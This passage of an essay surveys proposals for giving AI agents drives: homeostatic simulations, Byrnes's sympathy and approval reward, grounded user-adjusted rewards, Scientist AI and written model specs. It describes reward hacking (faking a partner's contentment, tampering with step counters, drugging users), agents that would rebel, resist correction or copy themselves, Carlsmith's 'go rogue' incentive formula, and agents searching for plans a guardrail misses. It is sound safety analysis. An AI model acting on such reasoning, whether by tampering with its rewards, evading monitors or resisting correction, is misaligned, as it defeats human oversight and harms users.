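Observing the partner made no difference unless the partner's state also affected the reward. This follows almost directly from the formula, since information about the partner can't change a reward that doesn't depend on the partner's state.

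More surprisingly, the uncoupled agents let their partners starve even though this ended the episode for both. This is probably because a homeostatic agent at its set point loses nothing when an episode ends, just as it has no reason to resist being switched off. An agent that earned a point for every step it survived would probably have fed its partner out of self-interest. Coupling is therefore necessary for helping under this reward, but not under every reward.

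In a second simulation, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. Both agents lost 0.003 units of energy per step, a meal restored 0.1, and the episode ended if either agent's energy moved more than 1 unit from its set point.

Yoshida and Man also used this row to test whether an agent could infer its partner's state from outward signs. A fixed network turned each agent's energy into five visible numbers, a crude stand-in for a facial expression. The agent had access to both its own expression and its own energy, so it could train a decoder to predict energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to its partner's expression. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived, over 20 runs. Ranges cover two ways of showing the agent its partner's expression.

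| What the agent had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set point and gets no food lasts about 333 steps, so the agents that only observed seem to have given their partners almost no food. Partners survived several times as long with coupling. The smaller differences are less certain because the margins of error are wide (±558 steps for coupling with a trained decoder).

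Even when the decoder was an untrained, random network whose output needn't have anything to do with hunger, partners lived three to five times as long as they would have without food. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and leave it unexplained. Perhaps the agents were lowering whatever number the random network produced, and in some runs feeding the partner happened to lower it.

In the third simulation, both agents roamed a field. At every step, each had a small chance of an accident that left it unable to move, and its partner then had about 300 steps to bring it food. Only coupled agents learned to do this. Uncoupled agents were also likely to need rescuing eventually, but the prospect of a returned favour wasn't enough for them to learn to help.

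The decoder works because both agents express their energy in the same way. A robot low on charge doesn't frown, so it couldn't learn what a human frown means by studying itself. It would have to learn from people's reports or labelled examples, either of which may be wrong or incomplete.

### Byrnes's account of compassion and spite

A brain can't read another person's needs directly either. Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem of inherited circuits, offers an explanation of how it might manage in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Suppose someone sees a friend burn a hand:

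1. Inherited detectors in the steering subsystem respond to the friend's face and voice, and switch on a signal that means roughly "this is a person". With experience, merely thinking about the friend switches it on too.
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws attention away from the observer's own body. The observer's learned model of feelings settles on whatever fits the scene, which is the friend's pain.
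3. A predictor that learned to forecast displeasure from the observer's own experience now responds to the friend's. The predictor doesn't learn during these moments. If it did, it would find that the friend's burn doesn't hurt the observer, and would stop responding.
4. The steering subsystem turns the forecast into reward. Its sign depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and its size on how important the encounter feels.

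Roughly, then,

reward = friend or enemy (+1 or −1) × importance × the other person's apparent feeling

This resembles the combined drive with a weight that varies by person. A friend's apparent pain of −3, multiplied by an importance of 2, gives a reward of −6, while the same pain in an enemy gives +6.

Byrnes calls the friendly version "sympathy reward". He thinks the same circuit also produces "approval reward". People react most strongly to others' feelings at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about them, so they learn to want others to feel good about them. Byrnes traces pride, status-seeking and obedience to social norms to approval reward.

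The parts of this account have very different amounts of support.

| Part of the account | Support |
|---|---|
| Inherited detectors for one's own species | Good, since nearly all animals have inborn behaviours such as mating and parenting |
| Cell groups in the hypothalamus for social behaviour | Good in rodents, for parenting and aggression |
| Flexible helping based on friendliness | Some, in rats |
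| Brief inattention to one's own body | Conjecture |
| A friend-or-enemy signal that reverses sympathy | Conjecture, with no known location |
| One circuit for both sympathy and approval | Conjecture |

In one study, rats freed trapped rats only if they were on friendly terms with them. Byrnes accepts that this behavior could occur without his circuit, because rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He found no evidence for or against rats going out of their way to harm rats they dislike.

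Other researchers' evidence fits parts of this account but does not confirm the circuit. Radtke (2025), in *Are We Wired for Kindness*, a video for the Society for Neuroscience, describes part of the hypothalamus responding when someone decides to give to charity. The review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* discusses how prolonged isolation might turn company from good to bad. This would mean that the value of other people can change sign, but it would not show that a single switch controls the change.

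Byrnes himself calls the specific circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. To look for the "person" signal, he proposes finding the brain's inherited face detector, tracing where its signals go and studying each destination.

Byrnes argues more generally in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that compassion has an inherited source. If programmers set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero in every situation, it would act at random forever and never begin to fight for justice. This shows that learning needs some reward, but the reward needn't be social. A child might learn to be kind because kind children get more help, just as people learn to value money. Byrnes could answer that a learned desire fades when it stops predicting reward, whereas people keep caring about strangers who will never repay them. That answer is reasonable, but habit and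 reputation might explain some of this behaviour.

A reader commenting on *Social drives 1* raised a problem for the friend-or-enemy signal. A soldier can feel compassion for a wounded opponent and still want to win the war, and people can resent a close friend who outdoes them at something they care about. The signal could change from moment to moment, but then the theory needs to predict when it will change.

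### How sympathy fails

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that just thinking about others' welfare can produce sympathy reward, even when they aren't present. Thinking about a distant friend's happiness can be pleasant, and a principle such as preventing suffering seems right partly because the thought of less suffering feels good.

An observer can also fail to feel sympathy. They may not be paying attention, or may notice a person's deformity rather than their face, so that the "person" signal never switches on. They may also see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe the sufferer is fine. Byrnes uses these mechanisms to explain dehumanisation.

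Sympathy makes this worse by giving people a motive to dehumanise. Watching a friend suffer is unpleasant, and looking away is often an easier way to end the unpleasantness than helping. Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why people ever pay attention to suffering, and suggests that part of the answer is approval reward, because people like to think of themselves as compassionate.

The worked example has the same flaw. Feeding the partner 3 units earns 27w, but if the partner's drive counts only while the agent is watching, looking away earns the full 36w, as long as the agent never looks back. Yoshida and Man's agents could not look away, because the simulator always supplied the partner's state or expression. A designer could keep counting the last estimate, but it would soon be out of date.

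Agents that do pay attention can still go wrong in at least three ways.

**Improving the signal.** An agent that judges hunger from a face earns as much by changing the face as by providing food. If a drug made the partner look perfectly content, the agent would earn 36w while the partner starved. This is a form of reward hacking. People could also exploit the agent's reliance on outward signs. Byrnes points out that anyone who can act well can manipulate a sympathetic person, and a user could do the same to a sympathetic chatbot by falsely claiming to be in agony.

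An agent rewarded this way can favour a person it sees vividly over someone in greater need. Suppose one person is 6 units short of food and in plain view, with a weight of 1, while another is 8 units short but known only from a line in a report, with a weight of 0.1. Giving 3 units to the person in view lowers that person's drive from 36 to 9 and earns a reward of 27. Giving them to the hungrier person lowers that person's drive further, from 64 to 25, but earns only 3.9. Sympathy can also go to things that don't need it. Byrnes mentions teddy bears and, more controversially, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine's efforts to help the chatbot LaMDA.

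**Overriding people's wishes.** Someone fasting for religious reasons may be 6 units short of food by choice, but the coupled agent would still earn 27w by slipping food into their drink. Byrnes gives the similar example of secretly giving unhappy people antidepressants. He thinks sympathy pushes people slightly toward doing this, but that approval reward usually outweighs it because most people would be ashamed to do it.

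Researchers could test all of these in simulations like Yoshida and Man's. They could let the agent turn away, let it change its partner's expression without feeding the partner, add a second partner that is harder to see, or include a partner that refuses food. Good results from a coupled agent that can only eat or pass food are weak evidence of how it would behave in these situations.

### Human-like drives as a route to safe AI

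In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes assesses whether engineers should give an AI something like sympathy and approval reward. He assumes that someone has worked out how the brain learns and is about to build a very capable AI on the same principles, so his conclusions don't apply directly to language models.

He thinks sympathy reward alone would be disastrous in such an AI, because an agent that only wanted people to feel good might keep everyone on a heroin drip. Approval reward is supposed to prevent this by making the agent take pride in being honest and respecting what people want.

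However, an AI trained by reward wouldn't have approval reward unless its designers wrote it in, and no one yet knows how to do that. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes argues that rewarding a robot whenever someone notices it following a rule would teach it to want to be noticed rather than to care about the rule. Language models behave somewhat as if they had approval reward, which he attributes to their imitation of people. He takes no position on whether this behaviour will last as the models become more capable.

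He also worries that human decency may depend on some chance of getting caught, which a vastly more powerful AI wouldn't face. But he observes that people care what a fictional character would think of them, even though they can't gain anything from that character's approval. He concludes that decency can survive great power, but only if the motives behind it develop in the right way.

Designers would also have to decide when to stop correcting the agent's reactions, as they would with a predictor of human flourishing. Byrnes leans towards continuing to correct them, mainly because human values already develop this way.

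Designers could at least leave out spite by fixing the friend-or-enemy signal at "friend". Byrnes notes that an agent doesn't need spite to stop a bully, since sympathy for the victim is enough. But in his account, people recognise others' feelings with predictors trained on their own feelings, so an AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in someone else.

His favourite option is an AI that enjoys working out what is true and tells people even when they don't want to hear it. He expects this plan to fail too, but thinks the alternatives are worse. His next step is to study how inherited differences in drives lead to different adult personalities, since some people turn out far more honest and considerate than others.

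Some of Byrnes's readers doubt that approval reward would be safe. One commenter on the 2025 post suggested that an AI might modify itself or fool people to get more approval. Another reported replacing the imagined people whose approval mattered to them with a fictional character they had chosen. This person then began to feel proud of selfish acts and was barely affected by the deaths of loved ones. This is only one person's report, but one would expect this failure if an agent can choose whose approval counts. Byrnes says he has strong concerns of the same kind.

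A commenter on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's post about approval, pointed out a further limit, which is that a wish for approval can keep a norm going but something else has to start it. Byrnes replied with a two-step account in which social patterns first arise from other causes. If he is right, an AI that sought approval would tend to adopt the norms of whoever it wanted to please, including bad norms.

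Other critics question whether the motives need to be human-like. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations that the AI actually encounters. Meeting this lower standard doesn't require anyone to understand compassion first. The essay concedes that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motives permit.

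A commenter on the July 2026 post argued that an AI needn't care about people if it is sufficiently averse to risk, because it would prefer a small, certain payment for cooperating to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes replied with an example in which the AI wants to avoid destruction by a rival AI. Rebelling gives it a 50% chance of complete success and a 50% chance of disaster. If it instead gives people honest advice and they accept the advice only 40% of the time, it faces a 60% chance of disaster, so even a cautious AI would do better to rebel. The commenter answered that the odds improve if people let the AI act on its own judgement. Byrnes objected that an AI free to act in the world could take what it wanted without being paid, so its behaviour would again depend on whether it cared about people.

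## Whether to give AI agents drives

Byrnes is looking for drives that would make a very capable AI care about people. Some researchers doubt that giving AI agents drives is the right approach, while others doubt that an agent can be built without them. Something has to determine what an agent does next, which could be a few built-in drives, a reward that users adjust, a person's instructions to a system with no drives, or values that a model absorbs in training.

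### A few wants in control

In an October 2026 essay for The Transmitter, Anthony Zador argues for learning from animals' wants. In a brain, a small set of wants has lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. Zador contrasts this with the final round of a language model's training, which rewards helpful, harmless behaviour. He considers the effect of that training superficial and easy to remove.

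Brain anatomy supports Zador's position. In Byrnes's division of the brain, the steering subsystem makes up less than a tenth of the whole, yet the hunger it produces can dominate a person's behavior for hours, and argument can't make it go away. The agent that dropped its objection during the July attack might have kept objecting longer if the objection had come from a drive outside the conversation.

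Brains are weaker evidence that drives lead to the outcomes a designer intended. Natural selection favoured drives that led to more descendants, yet people who inherited those drives use contraception. A wrong drive that has lasting control over behaviour may also be worse than a superficial one. A craving for sugar, for example, can persist in people who are trying to give it up.

Zador's contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) suggests a partial answer. Social animals cooperate, share and sometimes act selflessly, and people have harnessed these instincts through domestication. Breeders did this without understanding the brain circuits involved, by breeding from the animals that behaved well. But they had many generations to do it in, and they didn't have to worry that a wolf would act tame until it had a chance to escape, as a capable AI might.

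A separate drive system could also be easier to remove. If researchers could switch off the drives and leave the agent's knowledge intact, anyone who stole its weights could do the same and have a capable system without the drives that restrained it. A designer could make the agent do nothing without its drives, much as rats without dopamine stop seeking food. That would stop a thief who only removed the drives, but not one who could train in new ones.

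*Artificial Id* (2026) proposes an agent in which one part reasons and another supplies the drive. As conditions change, the drive can keep the agent on its current pursuit, lower that pursuit's priority, end it or favour another. The design depends on the drive's signals matching what is good for the user, so the hard part of the problem remains. The paper's experiment tests a learning mechanism, but not the combined system or its safety boundary.

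*From Language to Drives* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. Its motivational system uses knowledge from language and vision models to turn people's stated purposes into drives that guide what the robot learns. As with asking a language model to judge whether people are flourishing, the drive can only be as good as the model's understanding of the request.

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, argues in *Bounded Alignment* (2025) that drives are unavoidable. Even a robot waiter, in Minai's example, would need constant instruction unless it could set its own sub-goals, handle surprises and keep learning. Minai thinks these abilities require curiosity, a motive to learn and, most fundamentally, self-preservation. Minai warns that the same abilities would let the agent deceive and disobey, and that a lifetime of learning could erase its "factory settings" for good behaviour.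 Minai concludes that the best anyone can achieve is bounded alignment, in which the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

I find the step to self-preservation the least convincing. An animal needs to preserve itself because nobody can restore it from a copy, but operators can restore a program that way. An agent with satiable rewards can also do useful work while having little reason to resist being switched off.

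Minai's standard is also lower than it sounds. If copies of one agent take a billion actions a day and 99.9999% of them are acceptable, 1,000 actions a day are unacceptable. The copies would share the same faults, whereas a badly trained dog usually affects only one household.

### Rewards from the world, adjusted by users

Richard Sutton, who helped to invent temporal-difference learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. As Taha quotes it in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, it holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one number:

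goal = make the expected value of r1 + r2 + r3 + … as large as possible

Here r1, r2 and so on are the rewards the agent receives at each step. If the hypothesis is correct, a designer can express any goal by finding the right reward.

Some preferences are hard to express as maximizing expected reward. A parent with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child. But the expected reward of the toss is the average of the rewards for the two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both. If the outcomes earn 4 and 6, for example, the toss has an expected reward of 5. A defender of the reward hypothesis can account for the parent's preference by adding a reward for fairness. But if the designer can add a new reward for every awkward case, the hypothesis gives very little guidance about which rewards to choose.

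In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, suggest where rewards might come from (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They object that language models usually learn from human prejudgement. An expert rates a cake recipe, for instance, without anyone baking the cake, so the model can't discover a recipe that is better than the expert thinks. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happened. A person could report how the cake tasted, a language tutor could use exam results, and a health assistant could use heart rate and sleep.

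They cite AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, as evidence that experience can go beyond human examples. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking system.

An agent that pursued a single signal would be hard to direct, so Silver and Sutton suggest a second level of learning. A neural network would choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's feedback would adjust that network over time. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might be

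reward = a × extra thousands of steps + b × extra hours of sleep

Suppose a and b both start at 0.5. The agent nags the user into taking 10,000 extra steps a day, which cuts their sleep by two hours, and it receives a reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4. The user complains of exhaustion, so the system lowers a to 0.2 and raises b to 3. The same routine now gives a reward of 0.2 × 10 − 3 × 2 = −4, and the agent has to find a gentler one.

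Silver and Sutton count this as a safety benefit, because people could correct a bad reward before it did much damage. For example, an agent told to make paperclips would change course once people became concerned. They also expect the time needed for real-world experiments, such as drug trials, to slow any runaway self-improvement. They accept that people would have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents which stop thinking in human terms may be harder to interpret.

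Byrnes thinks the plan would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that an agent can strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If the shaker adds 100,000 steps and doesn't reduce the user's sleep, the agent earns 0.2 × 100 = 20 even after the correction. If the system stopped counting steps, the agent could still earn its reward by drugging the user to sleep. Byrnes calls the space of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". Letting users choose among a hundred signals doesn't help if every combination rewards something dangerous. Rewarding good feedback doesn't help either, because the agent could force the user to give it.

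Engineers normally deal with such problems by turning the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for a long time and then fail abruptly, once an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Correction also comes too late for some plans, such as the agent copying itself to another computer.

He doesn't make the same prediction about today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says he thinks a language model almost always produces skilful output because a person would have written something similar, whereas an agent that learns like a brain produces it as part of a plan the agent wants to carry out. Such an agent could watch a man queue for ice cream and learn how to get ice cream without learning to respect queues. Most people would pick up some of that respect because they have social drives, and a language model would pick it up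 by imitation.

Silver and Sutton compare their method to the way people set goals for one another and revise them, and do not promise perfect alignment. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that making the method safe still needs an enormous amount of research. One could limit the agent to rewards over the next hour, but Byrnes notes that this would give up the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

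Experience so far fits both sides. In 2025 Byrnes predicted that companies would soon fix the flagrant dishonesty of models like o3 by ordinary debugging. By December 2026 Gray Swan found that the best models cheated in about 1% of runs, though the worst did so in more than half. Debugging clearly can work on models that don't evade it. Byrnes expects early success, so these results hardly count against him, but that also makes his view hard to test before it matters. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) says the threat he is working on has not changed since 2019.

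### A world model that wants nothing

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes building AI that models the world but has no drives. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that AI agents able to plan and pursue goals across almost any task could lead to misuse or even an irreversible loss of human control. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Cohen had earlier argued that a sufficiently capable agent would seize control of its reward, but a system that isn't trying to obtain anything has no reason to do so.

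A system could plausibly understand something without wanting it. A listener with musical anhedonia, for example, can follow a melody perfectly well without caring whether it continues.

But people will want to use such a system to get things done. Suppose someone writes a short program that queries the predictor for which of 50 actions would be most likely to raise a company's profits, carries out the top answer, reports the result and repeats. The program as a whole pursues profit, even though the predictor still has no goal of its own. If the predictor correctly ranks misleading an auditor first, the program will do it. V-JEPA 2 already works in a similar way, with a person supplying the goal and a robot arm pursuing it.

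So a predictor can stay free of goals while the system around it acquires them. Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail on other agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 would be harmful, and the guardrail catches 99% of harmful actions. On average, 0.1 harmful actions would get through. This figure assumes that the agent isn't searching for plans the guardrail rates as safe. An agent that did so would tend to find the 1% of harmful actions that the guardrail misses.

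Even the predictor must be trained carefully, because a forecast can make itself true. If a trusted system gives a bank a 95% chance of collapse, customers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. If the system were rewarded for accuracy after people had acted on its forecasts, it could learn to prefer self-fulfilling ones. Training it only on records of past events would avoid this, since its answers can't change them.

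Science also involves deciding what to find out. A system that chose its own experiments would need to prefer some information to other information, which is a form of curiosity. People could choose the experiments instead, using the system's estimates of what each would reveal. The preferences would then come from people, but the work would move at a human pace.

### Values taught in words

AI companies mostly write down how a model should behave and train it to behave that way, without a separate drive system. For example, they can have a model judge which of two answers better follows a principle and use its judgments as the score in reinforcement learning.

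In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, which *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) describes as a central alignment tool that will strongly influence what Claude does.

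In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, written when he was about to join Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a good argument for this approach. Evolution couldn't make people want to maximise their genetic fitness directly, because for most of history nobody had the concept. A language model learns what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean from human text before its developers try to teach it values, so they can train it towards concepts it already has. Carlsmith thinks this makes honesty easier to instil, though understanding the concept doesn't by itself make a model honest. He adds that anyone who draws lessons from models behaving badly in new situations should also draw them from the cases where models behave well.

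He also thinks that the model's long-term goals don't have to be exactly right, because developers need it to follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, not to run the world. He describes a model's incentives in terms of four things: its satisfaction with the best permitted option, its inhibition against breaking the rules, its aversion to failing, and its ambition for power. One simple way to combine them, where p is the chance that going rogue would succeed, is

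go rogue if p × ambition − (1 − p) × failure aversion − inhibition > satisfaction

Suppose ambition is 100, failure aversion 20 and satisfaction 10. With p at 0.5, the first two terms come to 50 − 10 = 40, so an inhibition of 30 is enough to keep the model compliant. With p at 0.9, they come to 90 − 2 = 88, so the inhibition has to be 78. Teaching a model to refuse certain acts can therefore make up for odd goals, but the refusals have to be much stronger in a model that would probably succeed. Carlsmith says that relying on such refusals in AIs smarter than people seems extremely dangerous.

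Zador's objection applies here, because nothing in the model's code forces it to obey the document. The reward-seeking results for o3 raise a more specific worry, since they suggest that rewarding a model for success at tasks may weaken the values a company taught it earlier. However, those versions of o3 had no safety training, and companies can keep teaching values throughout training.

*Against Coercion* (2026) objects to the present course for a different reason. It describes the control of AI as a threat, in which the AI must adopt its makers' values or be modified or destroyed. The threat works only if the AI values its own survival and its designers keep a permanent advantage over it. This description seems wrong for most training, which changes a model's weights whether or not the model fears anything. It better describes a model that already has other goals and behaves well to avoid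 losing them. Developers would then be relying on their advantage over the model, perhaps without knowing it.

One proposed improvement is to give agents a more stable identity. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* recommends preserving memory through updates unless there is a safety reason to remove it. An agent with a settled character might be harder to talk into an attack, but also harder to correct if that character turned out badly.

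### Whether the agent could be wronged

Animals and thermostats both have set points, but only an animal can be wronged by being kept away from one, such as by being left hungry. If valuing things is part of what gives a being interests, then building valuation into an AI agent may make it somewhat less like a thermostat and more like an animal.

Some people take this as a reason to avoid drives. The Good Determinist (2026), in *Why and How Not to Build a Conscious Robot*, doubts that sentience requires a biological body and warns that artificial agents might suffer acutely. On this view, whether consciousness is good depends on what it contains, so nobody has a duty to create more of it. The Good Determinist recommends withholding the capacities that seem to bring consciousness in living things, and associates sentience with both homeostatic and cognitive functions. Following this recommendation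 would rule out much of what a builder of drives wants to add.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, which would make conscious machines less likely. He still thinks it is a bad idea to create AI that is conscious or even seems to be.

In *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposes designing systems that no current or future theory of consciousness could count as conscious. He argues that engineers can do this without first explaining consciousness, because they only need to stay far away from anything that might produce it. The approach is a sensible precaution, but Hoel promises too much by including future theories. Nobody can check a design against a theory that nobody has thought of, and some existing theories imply that almost everything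 is slightly conscious.

Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026). The company banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them from November 12. The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts dark fiction and research. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because telling models in training that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control.

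Suleyman's second argument could be right even if the first is wrong. A model might suffer and also become harder to control once it learned that its suffering mattered. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on documents that differ only in what they say about its welfare, then comparing how readily each accepts correction. If the copy told that its welfare matters resisted correction more, developers would have a reason to be careful about what they tell models. That result wouldn't show that models have no welfare, and it wouldn't count against treating them decently without telling them.

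Drives sharpen the conflict because an agent with set points has something like interests built into its reward, regardless of what anyone tells it. The drive formula also suggests a trade-off between motivation and suffering. A need that stays close to its set point gives the agent little reason to act, while a large gap motivates it strongly but may also cause suffering if the agent is capable of it. Pain asymbolia suggests that a signal can carry the information without the distress, but the motivation to pull away may disappear too, so a designer may not be able to keep the motivation without the suffering.

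The number of copies also matters. Suppose a certain kind of drive has a 1% chance of causing suffering, and a company runs a million copies of an agent with that drive. The expected number of suffering agents is 10,000, but the actual number would probably be either zero or a million. A small chance of a mistake on that scale is worth some effort to avoid, even for someone who thinks Suleyman is probably right.

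### What each proposal would need to demonstrate

Companies have used written principles very widely, so that approach has a long public record of failures. The other three approaches have much shorter records, mainly because hardly anyone has tried them on capable agents. A fairer comparison would combine the same world model with different sources of motivation and give each version the same chance to cheat unnoticed.

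| Proposal | What supporters need to show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in wants | The wants survive long tasks, persuasion and further training, and lead to what the designer meant | The agent satisfies them in unintended ways, or someone removes them without harming its abilities |
| Grounded rewards that users adjust | Corrections still work on agents that are able to avoid them | Better planners tamper more with sensors or with users' feedback |
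| Scientist AI | It gives useful forecasts and recognises harmful plans designed to get past it | It favours forecasts that make themselves true, or agents learn to exploit its mistakes |
| Values taught in words | The model keeps to them when breaking them would earn reward and it believes nobody is checking | Further reinforcement learning makes it follow the grader instead |

Anyone who builds an agent with wants of its own would also need evidence about whether unmet wants can hurt it. The experiments in the table measure only what an agent does, so they can't supply that evidence.
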